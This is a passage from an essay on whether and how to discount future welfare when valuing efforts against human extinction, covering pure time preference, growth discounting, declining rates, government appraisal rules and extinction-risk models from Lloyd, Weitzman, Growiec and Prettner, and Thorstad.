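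Lloyd asked people about a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker that contains two missiles. In five days, one will destroy Town One, which has 5,000 inhabitants. In seventy years, the other will destroy Town Two, which will then have 6,000. She can disable only one. Many of the people Lloyd asked thought she should save Town One.

A low discount rate is enough to favour Town One in this example. The woman should save Town One if the discount factor for year 70 is below 5/6, which holds for any δ above about 0.26 per cent a year. At 1 per cent, she should save it even if Town Two had 10,000 inhabitants. People who share the intuition about the original case may well reject this conclusion.

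Ramsey blamed pure time preference on a weak imagination, and people may well picture their own old age less vividly than the coming week. Lloyd doubts that weak imagination explains the answers about the bunker. Both towns are full of strangers, and he stipulates that little will change in seventy years, so one town should be as easy to imagine as the other.

To explain why closeness might matter, Lloyd introduces the "region of moral concern", the part of space and time that a person could still affect under the laws of physics. Nobody can change the past, and no influence travels faster than light, so the region starts at the person's present location and widens into the future. A person can have duties only about events within this region. The woman in the bunker has almost the same region as the residents of Town One five days later. The residents of Town Two cannot influence seventy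 years of events that she and the residents of Town One could. Lloyd suggests that sharing a moral burden creates a special obligation, as friendship does.

Lloyd's proposal faces several objections.

- Beard and Kaczmarek imagine a man who can rescue either his daughter or his ex-wife from a fire. The former couple are now strangers but have the same duties to their children. If sharing actual duties strengthened the obligation to rescue, he might have to save his ex-wife first, which they find preposterous. Lloyd told them that he had chosen possible influence over actual duties partly to avoid such cases.
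- They also point out that people living now might have owned slaves, and would then have owed reparations that later generations could not share. It seems absurd that this merely possible guilt should strengthen what people now owe to one another.
- Lloyd admits that he doesn't yet know how to define the degree of overlap between two regions, partly because space and time may have no limit. This is a serious gap. If the regions extend billions of years into the future, a gap of seventy years removes only a tiny fraction of them, and the argument might justify almost no discounting. It gives no way of working out a rate.
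- A being that can't have duties, such as an animal, has no region of concern at all. The argument therefore gives no reason to care less about an animal's suffering because it comes later.

The intuition about the two towns could still be right even if this explanation of it fails. But Lloyd himself thinks it can't support a constant rate. A constant rate eventually makes one life today outweigh a billion later lives, after about 2,070 years at 1 per cent and about 690 years at 3 per cent. Lloyd finds that extremely implausible at any distance, so he gives the discount factor a floor above zero. He argues that everyone has a general duty to save people from harm, and that special ties can only add to it.

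Setting a floor on how little later lives can count brings back the problem of changing judgements, in the form that lets people reverse earlier choices. Suppose a life counts for 1 today, 0.5 in fifty years, and 0.4 in a hundred years or more. Somebody must choose between saving 100 people in year 100 and saving 130 in year 150. Today the second group counts for more, 52 against 40. When year 100 arrives, the first group counts for 100 and the second for only 65, so she has reason to switch to saving the first.

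Lloyd defends the switch by comparing it with duties to a spouse. A man wants to set up a charitable foundation and knows that he will outlive his first wife, an archaeologist, and marry a cancer researcher. Today he has a reason to commit the money permanently to a museum of ancient Mesopotamia. Once he remarries, he will have a reason to spend it on cancer research. He hasn't been irrational at any point, because his obligations have changed.

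#### Robust Temporalism and extinction

Lloyd applies his view to existential risk using figures that Greaves and MacAskill collected. In those figures, $3,500 given to the Against Malaria Foundation saves one life. The lowest cost estimate for reducing extinction risk from biotechnology is $0.10 per year of life, or $7 for a life of seventy years, so the same $3,500 would add 500 future lives in expectation. Nearly all of those lives are so far in the future that they get only the minimum weight his view allows. If that weight is somewhat below 1/500, the money should go to malaria prevention. Lloyd thinks such a low minimum is reasonably plausible, since the duty to save one person tomorrow may well be stronger than the duty to save 500 people in a million years.

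This is the best case in the literature for letting time preference change a decision about extinction, since it avoids the constant discount rate that gives the far future almost no weight. It changes where a particular donation should go, but it doesn't make extinction a minor concern. At a weight of 1/500, Greaves and MacAskill's most restrictive figure of 10¹⁴ future lives still counts as 200 billion lives today, or 25 times the number of people now alive. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth two billion lives, almost a hundred times the figure at a constant discount rate of 3 per cent.

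The lives that a catastrophe ends directly are a separate matter. In the bunker example, the seventy-year delay reduces the second town's priority over the first, but the woman still may not leave both missiles armed and read a book. Someone who neglects a threat due in 2090 needs to name a more urgent rescue that the same money or effort will achieve.

Lloyd also asks whether time weakens the duty not to cause harm as much as it weakens the duty to prevent it. Emitting greenhouse gases harms later people, whereas refusing to build an asteroid defence only fails to protect them. He notes that friendship strengthens both kinds of duty and thinks closeness in time may do so too, but he leaves open whether the two duties should be discounted equally. Parfit would refuse any discount for inflicting grave harm. On his view, partiality could never excuse a government for creating a new risk of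 extinction to make goods cheaper today.

### Help that travels one way

Beard and Kaczmarek use Lloyd's idea that influence runs only forward in time differently. They pair each person's region of concern with a "region of moral dependency", the part of the past that determines how things are for that person now. Later people have smaller regions of concern, and larger regions of dependency because more people have had the chance to help them. Beard and Kaczmarek want everyone to receive an equal amount of care. If people today showed equal concern for everyone they can affect, later people would receive more care in total, since both earlier people and their own contemporaries can help them. They conclude that people today should favour one another, as in the case of the two mineshafts joined by a one-way tunnel.

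Two more mining cases develop the argument. In shaft C, either of two miners can save a third miner. In shaft D, 200 miners can each save one of 100 others. If one of the two miners in C does nothing, the rescue depends on the other. If one of the 200 in D does nothing, 199 potential rescuers remain, and 99 of them could also refuse without anyone dying. Beard and Kaczmarek think the potential rescuers in C have the stronger duty. People today resemble them because only people today can help their contemporaries.

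In the other case, a miner climbing out of a collapsed shaft passes many trapped colleagues, whom she can reach more easily than people on the surface can. It would still be unfair to make her do all the rescuing just because that is efficient, and she may expect others to come down and help. Similarly, early generations can often help later ones cheaply through long-term investment, but the low cost alone shouldn't oblige them to do all the work.

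Under Beard and Kaczmarek's test, the burden is fair if the future benefit exceeds the present cost by more than the long-term rate of interest would produce. The investment is then an especially good use of resources, and people today can't complain about paying for it. At 3 per cent interest, a benefit in fifty years must be about 4.5 times its cost. At that rate, reducing the risk of extinction in year 50 by one percentage point is worth 27 days of the world's welfare, so a programme costing a few dollars a head could easily pass the test if it reduced the risk by that much.

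The mining cases are also a poor analogy for extinction. They compare people who can be saved now with people whom somebody else can save later, but only people who live before an extinction can prevent it. If the extinction would happen in 2090, each year that passes leaves one year less to prevent it. If a defence takes thirty years to build, people must start building it by 2060, and those people are in the position of the miners in shaft C.

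Beard and Kaczmarek consider a choice between preventing an early, fairly small catastrophe and preventing a later, more severe one. They think that, realistically, only people today can prevent the earlier catastrophe, while later generations have some chance of preventing the other. Prioritising the earlier one is then reasonable, but only because of that chance. They don't regard their theory as an argument for neglecting extinction.

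### Endless futures

Some economists defend a positive δ because the undiscounted welfare of an endless future usually has no finite total. Tjalling Koopmans, Peter Diamond and others showed that, even when endless futures are ranked without adding up welfare, treating all dates equally conflicts with other conditions that seem reasonable for such rankings.

The Pareto principle can conflict with the view that the order of generations never matters. In one future, welfare alternates for ever between 1 and 0, starting with 1. Another is identical except that the second generation has 1 instead of 0. The Pareto principle ranks the second future higher, because one generation is better off and none is worse off. But both futures contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so reordering the generations can turn either into the other. Anyone who thinks that order never matters must therefore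 call the two futures equally good. The published theorems rely on different sets of conditions, and many include continuity, which roughly means that tiny changes in welfare shouldn't cause jumps in the ranking.

Greaves describes several replies. The economist Christian Gollier argues that a government needs to know only whether a plan improves on the present course, so it doesn't need a best plan. Greaves points out that this doesn't help when neither course has a finite or definite total. Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed that equal treatment is consistent with a complete ranking if one gives up the continuity condition. Others answer that humanity won't last forever, so the paradoxes of infinity are no guide to actual policy.

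The most damaging reply to using these theorems against concern for distant threats comes from Dasgupta, who points out that even if they require a positive δ, any positive value will suffice, however small. Greaves gives the example of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year, at which a billion years reduce the weight of a life by less than one part in 10⁹⁰. Accepting all the theorems therefore gives a reader almost no reason to care less about an extinction in fifty years, or even in fifty million.

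### What citizens want and what economists use

A last defence of discounting is that people do discount the future, and a democratic government should act on its citizens' preferences. Whatever Ramsey thought of the ethics of pure time preference, his theory made room for a version of this argument, because market interest rates depend partly on how impatient savers are, as Beard and Kaczmarek explain.

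The high discount rates measured in experiments are a problem for this argument. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) cites an analysis by Matousek and colleagues that pooled many experiments and found a mean rate of about 0.33 a year among adults, though estimates vary widely with the context. Economists' models of whole economies typically use about 0.05. If a government applied a constant rate of 0.33 to deaths, the death of all eight billion people in fifty years would count for about as much as 550 deaths today. At 0.05, it would count for about 660 million. A government that chose the higher rate could not claim to be carrying out the will of the people, because the experiments measure how long people will wait for money or better health of their own.

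Private impatience may reveal little about what people want for society. Lloyd cites a study by Jacobs and Matthews in which people who were more impatient in their own affairs were less inclined to discount in public policy. Another study found no connection between the two.

Shane Frederick asked about other people's lives directly in a survey published in 2003, and the answers depended heavily on the question.

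| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How does a death from pollution in 100 years compare with one next year? | 64% called them equally bad |
| Save 300 lives in this generation, or 100 in each of three generations? | 80% chose 100 in each |
| How many lives saved in 100 years equal 100 saved this year? | The median answer was 324 |
| Save 55 lives now and 105 in 25 years, or 100 now and 50 in 25 years? | 54% chose 100 now and 50 later |

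Caney uses the first two results as evidence against popular support for discounting. Lloyd replies that people may think two deaths equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one, and that the second question mixes time with fairness. He draws more support from the last two results. The median answer of 324 corresponds to a yearly discount rate of about 1.2 per cent, and anyone who discounts at a constant rate above about 0.8 per cent will choose the 100 lives now.

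Frederick himself questioned how robust the evidence for discounting was. Asking people to trade lives now against lives later may suggest to them that they ought to discount. They may also doubt that the promised lives will be saved so far ahead, which would be a judgement about probability. None of the four questions mentions extinction. Even a reliable survey would leave out the people with most at stake, since nobody born after it can take part.

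Economists' working assumptions also vary. Greaves lists Nordhaus's δ of 1 per cent, Weitzman's 2 per cent and, between them, the 1.5 per cent in the British government's 2003 guidance on appraising public projects. *Estimates of the social cost of carbon have increased over time* (2021) examines studies that price the damage from carbon dioxide emissions. They first used a δ of 1.5 per cent in 2011, and it became the most common choice in later years. That shows what modellers find convenient or conventional, and many may use the number to make their results comparable without endorsing it ethically. At 1.5 per cent, a death fifty years from now has 47 per cent of the weight of a death today. If total welfare stays constant, extinction in that year is as great a loss as 31 years of the world's present welfare.

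## Expected growth and uncertain discount rates

Most of the discounting in official rates comes from the expectation that later people will be richer. In the figures Greaves collects, growth accounts for 1.3 points of Stern's 1.4 per cent and 4 points of Nordhaus's 5. Without pure time preference, most of each rate would remain. Anyone who applies these rates to extinction therefore has to show that growth is a reason to care less about it.

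### What an extra pound does for a richer person

The growth term depends on η, which measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as a person gets richer. Economists usually assume that the welfare from one more pound is proportional to 1/c^η, where c is yearly consumption. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, as Nordhaus assumes, people in a century will be 7.4 times as rich. With η at 2, an extra pound would bring them 1/7.4², or about 1/55, of the welfare it would bring people today.

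The same reasoning applies to rich and poor people who are alive at the same time. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the British Treasury, recommend an η of 1.25 for both comparisons. At that value, an extra pound counts 2.4 times as much for someone with half the income. Someone who cites a high η as a reason to do little for richer descendants has an equally good reason to move money from today's rich to today's poor.

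Damage of £1 million in a hundred years is worth £247,000 today at Stern's discount rate and £6,700 at Nordhaus's, about 37 times less. Greaves attributes their dispute over how much climate action is worth its cost almost entirely to the gap between these rates. The gap in the growth terms produces a factor of 15, partly because Nordhaus expects faster growth and partly because he uses a higher η. The gap in pure time preference, δ, produces a factor of only 2.5.

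### Why a richer life is not a smaller loss

The growth term in the discount rate measures the value of a small change in a person's consumption. Extinction takes away whole lives, and richer lives usually contain more welfare.

If we suppose that life is just worth living on £1,000 a year, we can turn the formula for the value of an extra pound into one for the value of a year of life. With η at 2, we can write a year's welfare as 1 − £1,000/c, which is 0.95 for someone on £20,000 and 0.99 for someone 7.4 times as rich. The richer person's year is worth about 5 per cent more, although an extra pound is worth 55 times less to her. Applying the factor of 1/55 to the loss of her year would therefore understate that loss by a factor of 57.

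Converting lives into money doesn't change the result if the conversion is consistent. On the same assumptions, a year of life is worth £380,000 to the first person and about £21.7 million to the second, because she loses so little welfare with each pound she gives up. Discounting the £21.7 million for growth gives just under £400,000, again 5 per cent more than the first person's figure.

Toby Ord makes this objection in an appendix on discounting to *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. He argues that economists discount money for growth because extra money benefits people less as they get richer, but that the loss from an existential catastrophe isn't monetary. He therefore drops ηg from the Ramsey equation for such cases. He also rejects pure time preference, so he discounts only for the chance that another catastrophe comes first.

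Giving welfare less weight when it goes to people who already have plenty does not rescue the growth claim. Greaves describes the prioritarian view, which applies this idea by adding up an adjusted measure of welfare that rises more and more slowly. A prioritarian may therefore care less about making a good life slightly better. But because the adjusted measure still rises with welfare, the loss of a very good life is at least as great as the loss of a fairly good one.

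The Ramsey equation also assumes that the project under study doesn't change the size of the population. Greaves notes that using the same value function to compare populations of different sizes would commit its user to total utilitarianism, the view that adding happy people makes the world better. The discount rate on consumption doesn't show whether that view is right, because it measures how much consumption is worth giving up today for one more unit in 2126, assuming people will be alive then to consume it.

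British practice has long made a similar exception for health. Before the 2026 review, the government discounted health benefits at 1.5 per cent instead of 3.5, arguing that the growth term was irrelevant to them. Freeman and Groom recommend ending this separate rate for consistency. Departments would convert health into money year by year and discount it like everything else. They point out that the result barely changes if the money value of health rises by 2 per cent a year. A health benefit a century away keeps 22.6 per cent of its weight under the old method at a constant 1.5 per cent, and 23.2 per cent under the conversion method at a constant 3.5 per cent.

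### Paying for prevention, and disasters with survivors

Growth discounting applies to the cost of preventing a catastrophe, but not to the value of the lives protected. If later people are richer, paying the same amount is less of a burden to them. At Nordhaus's growth term of 4 per cent, a $20 billion defence paid for in fifty years is equivalent to spending $2.7 billion today, and a programme costing $1 billion a year for a century is equivalent to spending about $25 billion today instead of $100 billion.

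Money spent on prevention could also have gone elsewhere. Greaves distinguishes whether a project is better than consuming the money now from whether it is better than another investment. She cites Bjørn Lomborg, who argues against climate measures on the grounds that many unfunded development projects in poor countries offer higher returns. One could raise the same objection to an asteroid defence. At 5 per cent, $1 billion grows to about $12 billion in fifty years, which could pay for a great deal of later protection. But the comparison has to include the chance that nobody survives to use the money.

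Some existential catastrophes leave survivors, who may be poorer than people today. If a collapse halves consumption over the next fifty years, g is about −1.4 per cent and, with Nordhaus's values for δ and η, the discount rate is −1.8 per cent. Supplies worth £100 delivered in year 50 are then worth £243 today, compared with £8 if consumption grows by 2 per cent a year.

Even a modest chance of collapse can account for most of the supplies' present value. If the probability of collapse is 10 per cent and that of a growing economy is 90 per cent, the supplies are worth about £32 today, of which £24 comes from the possibility of collapse. This method works for a small stock of supplies, but the fall in everybody's consumption is too large to value with a single discount rate. Measuring that loss requires comparing total welfare with and without the collapse.

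Freeman and Groom apply similar reasoning to public projects that do most good when society is in trouble, such as pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. They recommend a starting discount rate of 1.5 per cent for these projects, half the rate for ordinary ones. A vaccine factory may stand idle in most years, but it is most useful when people are poorest and most need help.

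### Why an uncertain rate falls with distance

Nobody knows how fast the economy will grow over two centuries, so nobody knows the right discount rate for goods. Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that this uncertainty supports using a discount rate that declines over time, an argument Greaves calls "celebrated".

Suppose the right rate is constant but unknown, with equal chances of being 1 or 7 per cent. The average of the two is 4 per cent, and it would be natural to use that. Weitzman averages the discount factors instead, because they are the weights that multiply a future benefit. For a benefit in 200 years, the factor is exp(−2), or 0.135, in the first case and exp(−14), or less than a millionth, in the second. Their average is 0.0677. A single constant rate of about 1.35 per cent would give the same factor:

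−ln(0.0677)/200 ≈ 0.0135.

The effective rate depends on how far away the benefit is.

| Years from now | Average discount factor | Effective yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.961 | 3.96% |
| 10 | 0.701 | 3.56% |
| 50 | 0.318 | 2.29% |
| 100 | 0.184 | 1.69% |
| 200 | 0.068 | 1.35% |

The rate falls because the 7 per cent case soon contributes little to the average. After fifty years, about 95 per cent of the remaining weight comes from the 1 per cent case, and the effective rate approaches 1 per cent in the long run.

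The effective discount rate declines over time only if the uncertainty lasts. If a coin toss chose between 1 and 7 per cent afresh every year, high and low rates would largely cancel out and the effective rate would stay at 3.96 per cent. Freeman and Groom examined British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that year-to-year variation was too small and too short-lived to produce much of a decline under the standard model. They found a strong decline only after allowing for uncertainty about which long-lasting growth regime the country might enter. They estimate that the risk-free rate should fall by 0.75 percentage points over a hundred years and change little after that.

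#### Averaging present or future values

The economist Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that the same uncertainty seems to support the opposite conclusion if one calculates the future value of money invested today instead of the present value of a future benefit. Over 200 years, £1 grows to £7.39 at 1 per cent and to about £1.2 million at 7 per cent. The average is roughly £600,000, equivalent to a constant return of 6.65 per cent. Under this method, the effective rate rises with the time horizon towards the highest possible rate.

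Preventing £1 billion of damage in 200 years is worth about £68 million today if one averages discount factors, but about £1,700 if one averages future values. The two methods would agree if the discount rate were known.

The two methods give different results because Weitzman's fixes the benefit in 200 years and treats its present value as uncertain, while Gollier's fixes today's payment and treats the future sum as uncertain. Neither method accounts for how rich the recipients will be. In a joint 2010 paper, Gollier and Weitzman showed that the methods give the same result once each pound is valued by the welfare it brings.

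In the special case where δ is zero and η is 1, the discount rate equals the growth rate. In the 7 per cent world, £1 invested today becomes £1.2 million after 200 years, but people are also 1.2 million times as rich, so each extra pound adds proportionally less to their welfare. The investment is worth the same as £1 today. In the 1 per cent world it becomes £7.39, each pound is worth 1/7.39 as much, and the result is again £1. However, a guaranteed £1 in 200 years is worth 13.5p today in the 1 per cent world and almost nothing in the 7 per cent world. Its average value is 6.8p, as Weitzman said.

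Gollier and Weitzman concluded that the effective discount rate must fall towards its lowest possible value if part of the uncertainty is permanent. This is good support for declining rates on goods, but it doesn't justify restoring the growth term when valuing extinction, because their reconciliation works by pricing extra pounds.

Uncertainty about δ would directly affect how much weight extinction gets, but it is uncertainty about ethics. Consider someone who gives equal credence to a δ of 0.1 per cent and one of 3 per cent. If welfare stays constant, everything after year 50 is worth 951 years of the world's present welfare on the first view and 7.4 on the second. The average is 479 years, almost all of it from the low rate. But this assumes that a present year is worth the same on both views. If she assumes instead that the future is worth the same on both, the average is only about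 15 years. She can't use market or growth data to choose between these assumptions. On either one, the future after year 50 is worth more than it is at 3 per cent alone.

### What governments use

Britain was one of the first countries to adopt declining discount rates. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), which British public bodies use to appraise projects, has included them since 2003. Until October 2026 the schedule was 3.5 per cent for the first thirty years, 3 per cent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 per cent after that. The starting rate combined 0.5 per cent for pure time preference, 2 per cent for growth and 1 per cent for catastrophic risk.

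Freeman and Groom recommended lowering the growth forecast from 2 to 1.5 per cent and raising η from 1 to 1.25. They also subtracted half a percentage point for the possibility of rare economic disasters. This gave a risk-free rate of 1.875 per cent, which they rounded up to 2 after comparing it with government bond yields and other evidence. They then added 1 point because the benefits of most public projects are larger when the economy is doing well. The old rules had also added 1 point, but partly because a catastrophe might prevent the benefits from arriving, whereas the new calculation lowers the rate to account for disasters.

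The October 2026 Budget confirmed the new headline rate of 3 per cent. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), Freeman's employer.

In its 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, the White House budget office told agencies to use discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent when they assess regulations. The higher rate represents the pre-tax return on private investment. Agencies could add a calculation at a lower positive rate if a regulation affected later generations. A revision in November 2023 replaced the two rates with 2 per cent and allowed still lower rates for distant effects. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke that revision and reinstate the 2003 version.

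The table shows the present value, at these rates, of a harm that will cost 1 million pounds or dollars in a hundred years. For Britain, the 3 per cent starting rate is official policy, and the other figures in the second and third rows are the review's recommendations.

| Rule | Yearly rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| UK, before October 2026 | 3.5%, then 3%, then 2.5% | £51,000 |
| UK review, ordinary projects | 3%, then 2.5%, then 2.25% | £78,000 |
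| UK review, protection against disasters | 1.5%, then 1%, then 0.75% | £339,000 |
| US, 2003 version, lower rate | 3% | $52,000 |
| US, 2003 version, higher rate | 7% | $1,200 |
| US, 2023 version, at a constant 2% | 2% | $138,000 |

All these figures apply to harms measured in money. If the harm is to people's health and its money value rises by 2 per cent a year, a default that Freeman and Groom consider acceptable, the £78,000 becomes about £563,000. An official who discounts deaths in 2126 at the ordinary rate, without first raising the value of a life in line with incomes, treats them like a loss of spending money.

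The rules also handle very long-lasting losses poorly. According to HM Treasury, the British government has limited its calculations to 125 years since 2018. If extinction occurred in year 100, the calculation would include only the first 25 years of the lost future. Freeman and Groom recommend replacing the standard rates after year 125 with an explicit analysis of welfare, because small errors in a rate compound into huge ones. They recommend the same for projects big enough to change the growth of the whole economy, which would surely include a programme to prevent human extinction.

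## Extinction risk as a reason to discount

The survival claim is that later welfare should count for less because there may be nobody left to enjoy it. This is a claim about probability, so even someone who thinks it doesn't matter morally when welfare occurs can accept it.

Let h be the hazard rate, the chance per year that humanity dies out, given that it has not done so yet. If h stays constant, the probability that anyone is still alive in year t is

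S(t) = exp(−ht).

A project that would bring ten units of welfare in year t if anyone is alive to receive them brings 10 · S(t) units on average, where S(t) is the probability of survival to year t. This probability has the same form as the discount factor exp(−δt), so economists can treat extinction risk in their equations as if it were a rate of time preference.

The Stern Review's rate of 0.1 per cent a year implies about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that at the same rate humanity would have a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000. The essay describes the figure for a century as plausible and the two for longer periods as much too low.

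Discounting for extinction risk has little effect over a few decades. A harm fifty years away keeps 95 per cent of its weight at Stern's rate, and 89 per cent even if the risk of extinction is 20 per cent a century. Extinction risk therefore gives very little reason to care less about a threat because it is decades away. Like pure time preference, it has a larger effect on the value of the future that extinction would destroy. At a constant annual hazard rate h, humanity can expect to last another 1/h years, or 1,000 years at Stern's rate.

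The hazard rate should also include only events that would eliminate the benefits being studied. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that a nuclear war might kill most people without killing everyone.

### When a probability may become a rate

Parfit wanted decision-makers to use probabilities directly instead of a rate based on dates. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, defends the rate under two conditions. The event must lie outside the decision-maker's model, so that its probability doesn't depend on what she decides. Once it has happened, everything that follows must have the same value whatever she decided.

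Suppose a town is choosing between a cheap sea wall and a strong one. If an unrelated catastrophe has killed everyone by 2090, neither wall protects anybody in that year. That outcome adds the same amount to the expected value of both plans, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If the catastrophe has a 5 per cent probability, the difference between the walls in 2090 counts for 95 per cent as much as it otherwise would. On Mintz-Woo's account, a discount factor is the probability that the choice still makes a difference.

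Events other than extinction can also meet the conditions. For climate policy, Mintz-Woo adds a 1 per cent chance that humanity will have left the Earth by 2100, and another 1 per cent chance that people will live sealed off from the climate, perhaps under domes. Combined with Stern's figure for extinction, these give a tentative discount rate of 0.12 per cent a year. A plague unrelated to the climate would not qualify, because the number of people it kills depends on the size of the population, which climate policy can affect.

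Parfit objected that using a probabilistic discount rate misstates our moral view, because we then call remote harms less important when we mean that they are less likely. Mintz-Woo replies that the rate only weights costs and benefits for a present decision. A coin toss that pays £10 for heads and nothing for tails is worth £5 beforehand, although neither result pays £5.

John Broome prefers to list the possible futures with their probabilities, which makes the reasoning easier to see. Mintz-Woo agrees that this would give the same answer, but thinks a discount rate is more practical because the analyst doesn't have to put a value on human extinction. Broome also objects that if people living before Caesar's wars had discounted, they would have judged the World Wars less bad than those wars. Mintz-Woo answers that these people would have been unsure whether their decisions could still matter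 two thousand years later, while people looking back have no such doubt.

These replies work well for sea walls and carbon taxes, but not for decisions about preventing extinction. In those decisions, the analyst has to put a value on extinction, because the programme is meant to prevent it, and her choice affects how probable it is.

### Risk that the decision changes

Only background extinction risk, which remains whether or not a project goes ahead, can serve as a discount rate for that project. Suppose an asteroid is certain to kill everyone in 2090 unless somebody builds a deflector. Without the deflector, the probability that anyone is alive in 2091 is zero. An analyst who multiplies the deflector's later benefits by that probability will conclude that it is worthless, even though those benefits occur only if it is built. She should compare the probabilities of survival with and without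 the deflector.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues in *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare* (2018) that a higher risk from causes largely beyond our control, such as a collision in space, is a reason to sacrifice less for the future, while a higher risk from human causes, such as catastrophic climate change, may be a reason to sacrifice more. In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016), he compares this to a house that may burn down. The more likely a fire is, the less sense it makes to spend money on interior decoration and the more sense it makes to build a firebreak.

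Ng also found, to his surprise, that a higher risk can make people less willing to reduce it. A small calculation shows how both results are possible. If welfare is constant, the expected value of the future, in years of present welfare, is one divided by the total hazard rate. The table compares a programme that permanently removes all the changeable risk with one that removes only 0.01 percentage points a year.

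| Background risk per year | Changeable risk per year | Gain from removing all changeable risk | Gain from removing 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 500 years | 26 years |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 750 years | 6 years |
| 0.3% | 0.1% | 83 years | 6 years |

When the changeable risk triples, removing all of it becomes more valuable, but removing a small part becomes less valuable because most of the danger remains and shortens the future being protected. A higher background risk lowers both values.

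Which risks count as background depends on the decision. The risk of an asteroid strike is background for a decision about a carbon tax but not for one about an asteroid deflector, and the reverse is true of climate change. Some economists already build this distinction into their models. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* describes studies in which a warmer climate can cross tipping points at random. Those studies recommend deeper emissions cuts than models without such shocks do.

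### How a belief in extinction affects patience

In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner study what happens when people come to believe that extinction is more likely than they had thought. Each year in their model, a person of any age dies with probability m, and humanity dies out with probability M. New people are born at rate b. The model contains no other reason to discount, so any impatience in it comes from the risks of death and extinction.

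A selfish person benefits from next year's consumption only if both she and humanity survive until then. If M is the yearly risk of extinction and m is her yearly risk of dying from other causes, her yearly discount factor is (1 − M)(1 − m), so she treats the two risks alike. Someone who cares equally about all her descendants also counts births, which replace the dead. If b is the yearly birth rate, her discount factor is (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). When births and deaths balance, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1, and she discounts only for the risk of extinction.

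| Whose welfare counts | Yearly discount factor | With a constant population |
|---|---|---|
| One individual | (1 − M)(1 − m) | (1 − M)(1 − m) |
| A dynasty | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 1 − M |
| Society, in the long run | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 1 − M |

Growiec and Prettner also apply the model to a genetic lineage. A child carries about half of a parent's genes, so births only partly offset deaths in the lineage.

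Suppose a person's annual risk of dying from causes other than extinction, m, is 1.25 per cent, which gives an average life of about eighty years, and the annual risk of extinction, M, is 0.1 per cent. The selfish person then discounts at about 1.35 per cent a year and the head of a dynasty at 0.1 per cent. If both come to believe that M is 1 per cent, their rates rise to about 2.2 and 1 per cent, and both give consumption in year 50 36 per cent less weight than before. A rise in m would also raise the selfish person's rate, but it would leave the dynasty's rate unchanged if births rose to match.

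These formulas use the rates people believe, which may differ from the true rates. Growiec and Prettner warn that people may treat M as zero because extinction has never happened, and so do nothing about it. They also warn that people who accept that M is high may become more impatient and lose interest in investments with late returns, including investments in prevention.

*The Paradox of Doom* allows one exception. People who believe that a measure will lower M can approve it and lower their estimate of M at the same time. Its examples are a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities and some lines of AI safety research.

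Every serious proposal for preventing extinction is meant to fall under this exception, because nobody has a reason to fund a preventive measure that they don't expect to reduce the risk. The paradox has more force when a measure addresses one danger but leaves another in place. A government that comes to expect an engineered pandemic has less reason to pay for an asteroid defence that will be ready in 2080, or for a new railway, but this doesn't give it less reason to stop the pandemic.

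The result is also purely theoretical. Growiec and Prettner derived it from assumed preferences and constant risks, and did not measure how people's patience changes after they learn of an extinction risk.

### What it is worth to reduce a constant danger

The philosopher David Thorstad reaches a related conclusion without assuming anything about impatience. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that people who think extinction is likely this century often have a weaker case for reducing the risk than they suppose. He starts from a simple model by Toby Ord in which every century is worth the same amount v, humanity dies out in each century with probability r, and nothing valuable happens after extinction.

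A century counts only if humanity survives it. The present one therefore contributes v(1 − r) on average, the next v(1 − r)², and so on. The whole series adds up to

v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent a century, the future is worth four centuries like this one, and if the risk is 0.1 per cent a century, it is worth 999. Stern's 0.1 per cent a year comes to about 9.5 per cent a century, which is much higher than 0.1 per cent a century.

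Now suppose that a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and has no effect on later risks. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Survival secures this century and everything that follows, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r has cancelled out, so halving the century's risk is worth half a century whether that risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. When the risk is higher, the programme is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is likely to be shorter. Even removing the century's risk completely is worth only one century.

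If the programme instead cuts the risk by a fixed amount Δ, the gain is Δv/r, which falls as r rises.

| Risk per century | Value of the future | Cutting this century's risk by a tenth | Cutting it by 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 centuries | 10 years | 6 months |
| 2% | 49 centuries | 10 years | 5 years |
| 0.1% | 999 centuries | 10 years | 100 years |

Ten years of the whole world's welfare is an enormous benefit, and Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable. He disputes the claim that its value is astronomical, so that even a minute reduction outweighs any ordinary good. Matheny estimates that an asteroid defence would cost $20 billion and lower this century's risk by one in two million. If the total risk is 20 per cent a century, the defence does as much good as saving about 33,000 children who will each live another sixty years, at some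 $600,000 a child. If the total risk is 0.1 per cent, it does as much good as saving 6.7 million children at $3,000 each, which is cheaper than saving them with bednets.

Thorstad tries several ways of making the model more favourable. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth half a century. If the value grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. But when the risk is 0.2 per cent, cutting it by a tenth is worth 50 centuries in the first case and about 50,000 in the second, so the faster value grows, the more a high risk reduces the value of the cut. A programme that cut a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every century for ever would be worth only five ninths of a century.

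Longtermism is the view that the best things people can do today are those that most benefit the far future. Some of its critics rely on pure time preference or something close to it. Thorstad suggests that they could instead rely on a high risk of extinction, without having to claim that later people matter less.

### A time of perils

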